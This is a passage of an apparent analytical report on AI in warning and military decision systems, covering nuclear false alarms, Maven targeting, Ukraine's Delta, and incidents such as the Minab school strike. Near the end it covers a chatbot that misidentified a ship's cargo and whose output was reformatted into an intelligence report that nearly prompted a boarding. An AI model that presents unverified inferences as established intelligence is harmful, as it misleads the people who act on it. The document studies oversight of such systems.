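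People were in the loop throughout and had good contrary evidence within minutes. That evidence prevented any irreversible action, but the procedures continued because the checklists were based on the assumption that an attack could come at any moment. In a memo that Time later described, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that automated warnings might occasionally be misleading, and that there was no chance of "irretrievable actions" on the basis of ambiguous computer information. The events of June are consistent with his second claim, but two alarms are too few to show that there was no chance.

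Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow in September 1983, had less information to work with. A new satellite system reported one American launch, then four more. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence at first, because radar could detect missiles only later in their flight. US-Soviet relations were also far worse than in 1979, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov controlled no missiles and his superiors would have considered other information, so it is an overstatement to say that he alone prevented a war. But he reasoned correctly and independently of the satellite system.

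Which check worked depended on where the error arose. In November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors worked properly and the false data entered further along, so staff could identify the error by asking the sensor sites. In 1983, the sensor was wrong. A sensor had also been wrong on 3 October 1979, when, according to the National Security Archive, a radar in Oregon mistook an object in space for a submarine-launched missile and triggered a senior conference. In such cases, staff need a different kind of sensor or an argument about what the enemy could be trying to achieve.

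### Would AI have helped?

AI could plausibly have shortened several of these alarms. In June 1980, software that compared every command post's screen with the raw sensor data could have flagged the mismatch within seconds. A classifier trained on satellite recordings might learn to tell sunlight on clouds from a rocket's exhaust. The warning centres also have a lot of routine sorting to do. In 1979 and 1980, they held 1,500 to 2,000 of their lowest-level conferences a year about possible missiles, and judged fewer than 100 a year to be potential threats to North America.

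Training is the main difficulty, because no recordings of a real nuclear attack exist and developers would have to use simulated ones. A model trained on exercises might well have rated the November 1979 data as very likely to be an attack, since those data probably came from an exercise. Engineers could test how often the model mistakes a space launch for an attack, but they could test whether it recognizes a real attack only with simulations based on their own assumptions.

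Combining the sensors' reports can also remove the check that worked in 1979 and 1980, when officers could call another centre and ask whether any radar or satellite had detected a launch. If software merges everything into one assessment, such as "attack, 0.97", a call helps only if the person who answers can break it down into the separate sensor reports. Displaying each report beside the combined score would preserve the check with little effort, although officers under pressure might still look mainly at the score.

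A language model could imitate Petrov's argument that a first strike with only five missiles makes no sense. But an enemy who knew that the software dismissed small attacks could begin with a small one, perhaps aimed at the warning system itself. So it would be unwise to let AI cancel or confirm an alarm by itself.

The safest use of AI seems to be finding specific reasons to doubt a warning, such as a mismatch between two screens or a test message in the wrong format. An officer can verify these quickly, and a wrong suggestion wastes a minute or so. The case for using AI to declare that an attack is real is much weaker. Its judgment would have to be quick to verify and accurate about something that has never happened, and there is little prospect of demonstrating that accuracy.

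### Cash before a flood

Disaster agencies have better evidence on whether a warning changes what happens to people. Floods are frequent enough to test forecasts, and a forecast doesn't change what the river does. In July 2020, forecasts of severe flooding along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh triggered a United Nations scheme whose funding and rules were already in place. An early forecast started the preparations, and a later one released the aid. The World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka, about $53, to each of more than 23,000 households by mobile phone.

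*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared households that received the money with similar households that did not. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later, adults and children in these households were eating better, and the households had lost fewer assets and borrowed at lower cost.

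These effects are valuable for $53, but not all of them come from the forecast. The comparison group received no transfer, so the study mainly measures the benefit of having the cash. A cleaner test of early warning would give every household the same sum and vary only whether it arrived before or after the flood. The agency also did not choose recipients at random, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for.

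The trigger in Bangladesh used conventional flood models. AI could extend such schemes to the many rivers that have no gauges to measure their flow. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing et al., 2024) found that an AI model's five-day forecasts were about as reliable as a leading conventional system's same-day estimates, or more so. This is the clearest evidence that AI can provide more warning time, although someone would still need to send the households the money.

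### Between the warning and the response

The Bangladesh scheme worked partly because officials had decided in advance what would count as a warning, who would pay and how the money would be spent. Without those decisions, a forecast reaches someone who may believe it but lacks the authority or budget to respond. Hegre and colleagues write that organisations use conflict forecasts to encourage prevention or, "more realistically", to limit the consequences of violence. Several governments and international bodies include such forecasts on their dashboards, which shows interest but doesn't establish that anyone moved money or diplomats in response.

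Distrust is harder to fix, because a sensible warning policy can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose early aid costs $1 million and prevents $4 million of harm if a flood comes. Acting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 25%. An agency that acts on ten forecasts of 30% will spend $10 million. On average, three floods will come and the aid will prevent $12 million of harm, but the other seven warnings will be false alarms. A finance ministry that reviews each payment separately will see seven mistakes and may close the scheme before the next flood.

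The remedy is to agree on the expected share of false alarms at the outset and then judge the policy over many warnings. This works only if the forecast probabilities are accurate. If a model put the chance at 30% when it was really 10%, the agency would lose $6 million over the same ten payments. VIEWS's public scoring is useful for this reason, even when the scores are poor.

People can also grow too comfortable with false alarms. After the 1979 incident, the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman wrote of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Staff who have seen many false alarms end harmlessly may stop fixing the faults that cause them, or respond too slowly to a real warning.

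Conflict warnings have problems that flood warnings don't. A published forecast of civil war may offend the government whose cooperation an aid agency needs. Armed groups can change their plans in response. And if diplomacy prevents the war, the forecast will look like a false alarm, and the system may lose credibility. Researchers could partly correct for this by recording what governments did after each warning, but they would still have to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

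A preset trigger like those used for floods therefore suits only some responses to a possible war. An agency could agree to move food and medicine closer to a district when the district's forecast risk of fighting passes a set level, because the supplies do little harm if no fighting follows. Sending troops or evacuating an embassy is riskier, because the other side may read it as preparation for an attack. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command's duty controller could order a prepared response of this second kind, starting the bombers' engines, without waiting for the other command centres. The engines could be shut down again, but if Soviet intelligence had noticed them start, Moscow might have had to judge whether an attack was coming.

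## Deployed systems for sharing information and coordinating action

After a staff accepts a warning, it must share the same information with everyone who has to act on it and keep their actions from interfering with one another. Armed forces now do much of this with software. The best-documented example is the American Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to analyse drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it. By March 2026, every American regional command used the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

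### From a sensor feed to a signature

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains the workings in most detail, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents. In 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, took in 179 data sources. Systems like this combine drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Computer-vision models search the pictures and put a yellow box around each possible target, which then appears on a shared map. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes a version that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed for directing artillery, missiles and air strikes. Together, the two accounts give roughly this sequence:

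| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Merges the feeds and limits each user's view by role and clearance | Chooses which detection algorithms to run |
| Detect | Boxes and labels possible targets | Confirms or rejects each label |
| Select | Shows targets beside friendly forces and passes them along a queue | Removes unlawful or invalid targets and ranks the rest |
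| Match | Ranks the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Picks one |
| Approve | Sends the request up the chain of command | Approves or refuses it |
| Strike | Carries the order to the firing unit | Fires |
| Assess | Stores images and damage reports | Judges the damage |

People act at every step, but some steps require much more judgment than others. An analyst can confirm at a glance that a yellow box contains a truck, but it is much harder to tell whether the truck belongs to the enemy, and the picture may not show it.

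*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an October 2019 raid by American special forces on the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The Maven software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and people misjudged what it was doing there. People have to make more of these judgments when software detects more objects.

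Language models now let users question the Maven system in ordinary language. A former Maven technology officer told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can also help analysts with the harder work of interpreting an adversary's intent and developing courses of action. The NATO officer in charge of the alliance's Maven programme wants to turn command into a "machine-aided, predictive science", according to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*. That seems a long way off, since few tactical or operational models other than those based on physics have ever been adequately validated, according to research cited in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024).

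### Twenty people and two thousand

The most cited benefit of Maven is the staff savings described in Probasco's report for CSET. Using the software, the 18th Airborne Corps needed about 20 people to match the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Many consider that earlier cell the most efficient in US military history.

Probasco does not give a source for the comparison. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. The corps also shared data from the system under a research agreement, so the figures probably came from the corps, which knew its own staffing but also wanted the project to succeed. CSIS links the result to the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. These exercises start with simulations and end with units firing live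 rounds at practice targets, so participants did not face an enemy who hid, deceived them or shot back.

Probasco does not define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, minutes per target or the share of decisions that were right. She gives no accuracy figure and says the corps's commander judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, so the comparison seems to be about output. The Army could have scored accuracy as well, because the organisers of an exercise know where the practice targets are. Few accuracy figures are public, but in tests that Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and the corps's analysts 84%. The models have probably improved since then, and analysts check their labels, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a faster cell was equally accurate.

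The headcount is also hard to interpret. At least 21 companies helped build the system, and some of their engineers worked alongside the soldiers during exercises. The 20 people in the cell presumably don't include those engineers. The 2003 cell must have relied on outsiders too, so a full count might raise or lower the ratio.

Much of the saving may not have come from AI judgment. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering and the analysis took as long as before, 60 people could do the work of 2,000. Cukor's percentages are surely rough, but they suggest connecting databases could account for most of the saving. Satellites and communications also improved a good deal in the two decades between the cells.

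Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on Maven, has given a more modest figure. According to The Economist, he said a classified study found that staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower. Planning a whole operation is a different job from running a targeting cell, so both figures could be right.

Other researchers have since repeated the figure of 20 people. CSIS calls it the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, and CSET later used the corps's result as the standard for what AI might achieve in resupplying ammunition and planning air missions. But these mentions all rely on the same exercises, not on new measurements. The comparison is fair evidence that far fewer people can run a targeting process, but it can't show whether they choose targets better.

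The Army's next goal is for firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if two people had to look at every target.

### The pace of the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was a much larger test of Maven. American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system, according to CSIS. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer as crediting Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

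Critics doubt that people could check targets properly at this speed. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that operators have very little time to review the intelligence and that mistakes will follow. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Manson says the ability to cross-check is eroding. Witnesses made a similar complaint to Congress in September, Oliverio reported. The military replies that commanders always make the final decision.

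The pace alone can't settle this. A 15-minute check of each of the first day's 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, which 32 people could cover by working one eight-hour shift each. Planners had also probably prepared many of these targets before the war, when they had more time to examine them. But reviewers may have only a few minutes to check a mobile missile launcher, however many of them are on duty. A check of any length can also miss an error if it relies on old data, which media reports say contributed to the first-day strike on a girls' school in Minab.

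To settle this, the Pentagon would have to release the number of reviewers, the time they spent on each target and how often they rejected one. The rejection rate would be especially useful. If reviewers rejected almost nothing, either the recommendations were excellent or the review was a formality, and checking a sample of the approved targets could show which.

On many days, commanders may also have been able to allow more time for checking without striking fewer targets. Manson says the system's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included language models. The average of 340 strikes a day was about 7% of that, presumably because strikes were limited by the supply of aircraft, munitions and worthwhile targets rather than by the software.

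One of the more convincing benefits of AI in this war is faster threat warnings for pilots, which don't involve choosing targets. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credits AI with cutting the time needed to send these warnings to cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The figures come from the commander's own account rather than a trial. But pilots can use such a warning immediately, and a false one will usually lead them to take a detour rather than start a fight.

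The number of targets struck is a poor measure of whether AI improved decisions about the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces achieved their military objectives in under 40 days. By July, he had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. It would be unfair to blame Maven for this, since it was not built to choose war aims.

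### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine's Delta system is meant to coordinate units that have different equipment and headquarters. It began with Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that worked on drones and software. The defence ministry later took over development, and the government formally adopted the system in February 2023. Delta runs on ordinary laptops, tablets and phones. It combines reports from drone crews, satellites, sensors and people on the ground in one map. A drone crew that spots a Russian gun can mark it on the map, and an artillery unit in the next brigade can see the mark without waiting for a message to pass through both headquarters.

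The map would be useful without any AI, because one unit often has the information while another has the weapon. It can also show two units that they are about to attack the same target. AI adds sightings to the map. In 2024, the defence ministry said that its Avengers software, which searches drone video, was detecting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That is the operator's own count, and it may include the same tank twice if two drones filmed it. The number of separate vehicles confirmed later would be more informative.

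A shared map also attracts attackers. In December 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that attackers had used a hijacked defence-ministry email account to send Delta users fake security updates containing malware. A stolen login may reveal what many units know, whereas a captured paper map reveals only one unit's knowledge. An intruder who could add false marks would be more dangerous still, because other units might act on them. Limiting what each user can see reduces how much a stolen login reveals, but it also removes some of the benefit of sharing.

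### Mapping damaged buildings

After a tornado hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab worked with the American Red Cross to map the damage from satellite images. People labelled examples of damaged and undamaged buildings in the new images, and the software learned from these to classify the rest. The process took less than two hours per satellite scene. Researchers can check how accurate such software was because people eventually visit the buildings after a disaster.

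When the researchers compared the map with data collected on the ground, 86% of the buildings marked as damaged were damaged, and the map showed 80% of all the damaged buildings. In a town with 500 damaged buildings, such a map would correctly mark 400, miss 100 and wrongly mark about 65 others. That is accurate enough for deciding which streets to visit first, but not for deciding which families get no help. The two hours also start only once a picture is available, and a satellite may have to wait for clouds to clear.

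These scores don't show whether the map changed what the Red Cross did. A little more evidence of use comes from the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria a month earlier. Ritwik Gupta, a researcher behind a similar tool called xView2, told MIT Technology Review that at least two search-and-rescue teams had used it in the Turkish city of Adıyaman, and that workers had found damaged areas they hadn't known about. This is encouraging, but it is a developer's account and doesn't show whether anybody was rescued sooner.

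People in Rolling Fork had the unusual role of teaching the software what local damage looked like before it produced any answers, instead of only approving its answers at the end. This helps because, as Probasco and colleagues point out, a model trained to spot flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. A targeting staff could also teach its software with pictures from a new war zone, but the right answers would be harder to learn because satellite pictures taken after a strike may show that a building has collapsed without showing who was inside.

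### The people who fit the system together

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) argues that integrators, the people who connect developers with users and fit a system into an existing organisation, are responsible for noticing when a model trained in one place is about to be used in another. Developers may know little about command posts, and users may know little about how the software reaches its answers. Integrators help both sides specify the system, find suitable data, test the result, train the users and plan for a shutdown. They get little attention when things go well, and people tend to blame failures on bad design or user error.

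Cryptography can be mathematically strong and still fail in use. Müller and colleagues give the example of Japanese naval operators in 1942, whose repeated use of the same codeword for Midway helped the Americans discover that Japan planned to attack there. Better training and a rule to vary the codewords could have prevented this.

In the 18th Airborne Corps, the contractor ECS Federal did much of the integrators' work, bringing in suppliers, replacing some of them and helping to run a 90-day cycle of development and testing. Another company evaluated the results. When changing weather made detection worse, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms that became less accurate. This is a rare example of calibrated reliance outside a laboratory, by soldiers who knew what good output looked like and had engineers nearby.

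It may be hard to repeat on a larger scale. Harper reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, so at least half of the September users had used it for less than nine months. CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an exam, and that units regularly renew their certification to use such software.

The language model underlying a system can also change. Maven used Anthropic's Claude during the Iran war, but Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered agencies to move away from Claude within six months. Palantir says its platform works with many models. However, models gave noticeably different advice in the crisis games, so integrators would need to repeat any test whose result depended on the old model's judgment.

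### One error on every screen

Before Maven, targeting staff moved information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer. This was slow and must have caused many copying errors. But separate systems could also disagree, which gave people a reason to investigate, as it did during the false nuclear alarm of June 1980.

On a shared map, a wrong label reaches everyone at once. If the software calls the small boat near the frigate an attack craft, the label appears on the frigate, on the second ship and at headquarters, so a call to headquarters is no longer an independent check. The error can also spread to later steps, as other software ranks weapons against the boat and drafts orders for the helicopter. Feldstein similarly argues that because Maven's software does so much of the work of combining intelligence, a single design flaw can cause outsized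 problems.

Sharing also makes mistakes easier to correct. When an analyst finds an error on a shared map, one change can fix it for everyone, while an error on paper may remain in a dozen copies. The balance of benefit and harm depends on whether users can see where each item came from. If each mark shows its original sensor, its date and the last person to check it, an officer can tell three sightings from one sighting displayed three times, and can see when a building's label is years old. Integrators would have to build this in early, because the origin of data is hard to recover after several systems have merged it.

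### Why nobody can say how much these systems help

None of these deployments has a proper comparison group. The closest substitute is a study of Somalia, where Maven's computer vision came into use in December 2017. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, then 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), relaying figures from The Intercept.

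Minimum deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose about 2.4-fold. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. Even that rise may have little to do with AI, because shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes there. Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is sound, but the figures don't establish that it increased harm either.

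A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, from the same months and under the same rules. Outsiders can't do this, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Most public information comes from commanders, officials and Palantir, who have reasons to report successes, or from journalists and monitoring groups, who learn mostly about the harm, so neither set of cases is a fair sample. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries that don't assess the effects of their AI-assisted operations can't say whether the tools make things better or worse. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticizes the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm.

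The armed forces could learn much more without publishing secrets. Maven's software could record how long each reviewer looked at a target, what they rejected and what later assessments found. Auditors with security clearance could then check a random sample of targets, including rejected ones. In exercises, organisers could randomly assign crews to work with or without the software and score right and wrong targets separately. Every regional command already has Maven, so it is probably too late to compare commands with and without it. But the Pentagon could introduce new features in some commands a few months before others and use the commands still waiting as a comparison group.

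## Failures and near misses in real crises

Deployed systems rarely have a comparison group, but some of their worst failures have led to long investigations. Investigators can sometimes work out what the system displayed, what people noticed, how much time and independent evidence they had, and why somebody did or did not catch the error. These cases help explain how errors go uncaught, but not how often this happens.

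The older cases involve automation, not AI in today's sense. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes traditional systems, which follow pre-programmed rules and always give the same output for the same input, from newer ones that learn from large amounts of data. The person's job has changed less than the software, since an officer may still have only a few minutes to decide whether to trust a system's output.

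### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, an automated system that combines radar tracking, displays and weapons control. A navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing steadily in a civil air corridor and transmitting a civilian code.

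The crew told the captain something different. One sailor reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, which he had probably picked up from another aircraft because his equipment was still set to query the area around the airport. Others then called the contact an F-14 and, near the end, reported that it was descending towards the ship, though it was climbing through about 12,000 feet. Fogarty's team suggested that stress had led people to unconsciously fit the data to the attack they expected, and called this "scenario fulfillment".

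The captain, Will Rogers, had a little under four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He was also directing the fight against the gunboats while one of his guns was jammed and the ship was turning hard, so he relied on what people told him. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so a sailor had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen.

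One of Rogers's officers suggested to him that the contact might be a commercial flight. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat, but nobody told Rogers in time to stop him.

The Vincennes crew's main error was to depart from correct data, although people sometimes cite the case as an example of automation bias. The software may still have contributed. Later analysts pointed out that it had changed the airliner's track number during the approach and reused the old number for a distant American aircraft that was descending. A sailor who typed in the old number would have read the wrong altitude. This could explain some of the false reports, though stress could also have produced them. In either case, a more accurate radar would have made little difference, but showing the word "climbing" beside the track on the captain's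 display might have helped a lot.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects, classifies them by fixed rules and can fire automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the system misclassified a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, and a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot it down, killing both crew members.

According to the British board of inquiry, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules for that class covered missiles from around the world rather than just the ones Iraq was likely to have. The jet's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no wider picture of who was flying where. They had about a minute to decide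 whether to fire, and they believed they were under attack. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system mistook his F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, crews had kept their launchers on standby so that nothing would fire until a person acted. When a missile appeared on the screen, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready in case they were needed. But the system was still in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers became available. The procedure kept a person in the loop, but the officer's order allowed the launch without the officer intending to fire.

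The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic-missile attacks, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each attack. With so many friendly flights, even a very small chance of misclassifying each aircraft was likely to cause some losses. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, was better suited to a heavy missile attack than to this war. It recommended giving operators more control.

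Automatic operation still had value, because Patriot engaged all nine missiles successfully. A ballistic missile may leave too little time for a person to check much. But commanders could have changed the settings as the threat became clearer. Narrower rules for what counted as a missile would have protected friendly aircraft without requiring the crew to think any faster.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

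On 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been firing drones and missiles at the ships, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile. Both airmen ejected and survived. About a minute later, the Gettysburg fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The Navy published its investigation a year later. The problems that TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes involve conventional automation and procedure, not AI in today's sense.

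Several sources of information had failed or degraded at once. The friend-or-foe system, which queries an aircraft's transponder, and the data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had both been failing intermittently. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble. The sailors on watch did not know that the friend-or-foe system was down.

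That last failure matters most for a human check because it made an aircraft's silence a weaker reason for suspicion. If a working system gets a reply from 99% of friendly aircraft, only 1% of them will appear silent, so silence is a good reason for suspicion. If the system fails half the time, about half of all friendly aircraft will appear silent, and silence means very little. A sailor who thinks the equipment is working will therefore reasonably treat silence as stronger evidence than it is. A clear fault warning would have been more useful than advice to be sceptical.

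Amid confusion about what the Gettysburg was shooting at, calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group and had not helped to plan that night's air mission. A senior officer also blamed a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that people on the ship did not challenge the decision to fire strongly enough.

Navy investigators concluded that the captain had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. They judged his decision wrong given the information he had, and thought that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, because the friend-or-foe problem also affected other ships. It also began 15 training initiatives. Both software and training needed attention, so blaming only the captain or only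 the computer would leave out important causes.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit a primary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. It reportedly killed about 150 to 175 people, most of them children. Images and videos assembled by The New York Times (2026) indicate that a precision weapon hit the school around the same time as the attacks on the base, and one verified video shows an American-made Tomahawk missile striking the base.

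The evidence for American responsibility is strong, but Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the government had neither directly taken the blame nor released its findings. According to CNN, an independent investigation outside the regional command had submitted its findings in April, but officials wanted to examine failures that went back years. Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from leaks and anonymous officials.

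The reports largely agree that the target data were old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites satellite images showing the school and the base in one compound in 2013, but separated by a fence in 2016, with a new entrance for the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that an intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019. The analyst's tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its entry.

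If these reports are right, the warning existed for almost seven years. Reviewers could have had plenty of time and still missed it, because repeated reviews of one database are not independent checks. A recent satellite picture, or even a public map, might have raised the question quickly. American procedure includes a separate, optional step to verify the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it here. According to Military Times, a central question for the inquiries is whether a person had verified the target.

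#### Did AI contribute?

AI's role in the strike on the school is disputed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in the campaign and help choose weapons, but this doesn't establish what Maven did in the case of the school. The Decoder reports that the language model Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times account reprinted in the Oman Observer, states instead that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

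Officials told the Times in March that new technology probably hadn't caused the mistaken strike on an Iranian school, and that human error was more likely. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign said the same to Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. But according to Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, Bloomberg reported in September that an unreleased Pentagon review had found overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old images, flawed intelligence and staff cuts.

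These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because AI could have contributed to the strike without mislabelling the school. Software could have carried an old label from the database into a strike plan, and staff who trusted the software might have stopped checking the label. Yet people could have made the same mistake without AI, and the reported reviews before the war suggest that they had already missed the error several times. The public evidence does not establish that AI caused the strike, nor does it rule out that AI played a part. The most useful missing facts are what Maven displayed for this building, what age it displayed for the information, and whether anybody opened the underlying images.

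#### Changes after the strike

Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, reports that Palantir has upgraded Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making recommendations.

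Using more AI could be a reasonable response to this strike, because software is well suited to comparing thousands of database entries with recent images. Suppose that 1,000 targets include ten with dangerously old entries, and that an automated comparison flags nine of these plus 50 sound ones. At 15 minutes per entry, analysts would need about 15 hours to examine the 59 flagged entries, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000.

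The tenth bad entry would still get through, and staff might examine it less carefully because the software had not flagged it. The upgraded system may also approve the old label again if it still can't read the tool that held the analyst's note. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes how Palantir now emphasises civilian protection in selling its products. A test on targets with deliberately outdated entries would be a good way to judge that pitch.

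### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials called off the operation after finding that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

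The whole public account depends on anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN passage in which four sources describe plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military planes were already in the air. Only one called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

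*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the most detail about the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command reportedly asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI rewrite the result in the usual format for such reports, and the report went out to other parts of the military.

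Exactly how the analyst used AI is still unknown, as Keating points out, and so is how officials discovered the error. The chatbot might have invented a fact, misread a technical term or drawn a bad inference from ambiguous evidence, or the analyst might have asked a leading question. In the German trial with intelligence students, an AI search tool gave wrong answers when the question contained a false premise, but nobody has reported that this happened here. Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook example of automation bias, which is plausible, but it is hard to be confident without knowing what contrary evidence the analyst saw.

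The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Officers who received the report saw a familiar format, which normally suggests that an analyst has weighed the sources. They may not have known that a chatbot had produced the central claim. Careful reading wouldn't reveal this, but a line identifying the claim as AI-generated and linking it to the manifest and intercepts might. Schuler reports that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information produced with AI.

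How close this came to war is debatable. Boarding the ship could have led to a fight, but it could also have ended in an apology once the crew opened the containers. It was still a serious near miss, because a false claim had moved from one analyst's chatbot to forces preparing to act, and officials intervened only shortly before the operation.

### Lavender and the rules around it

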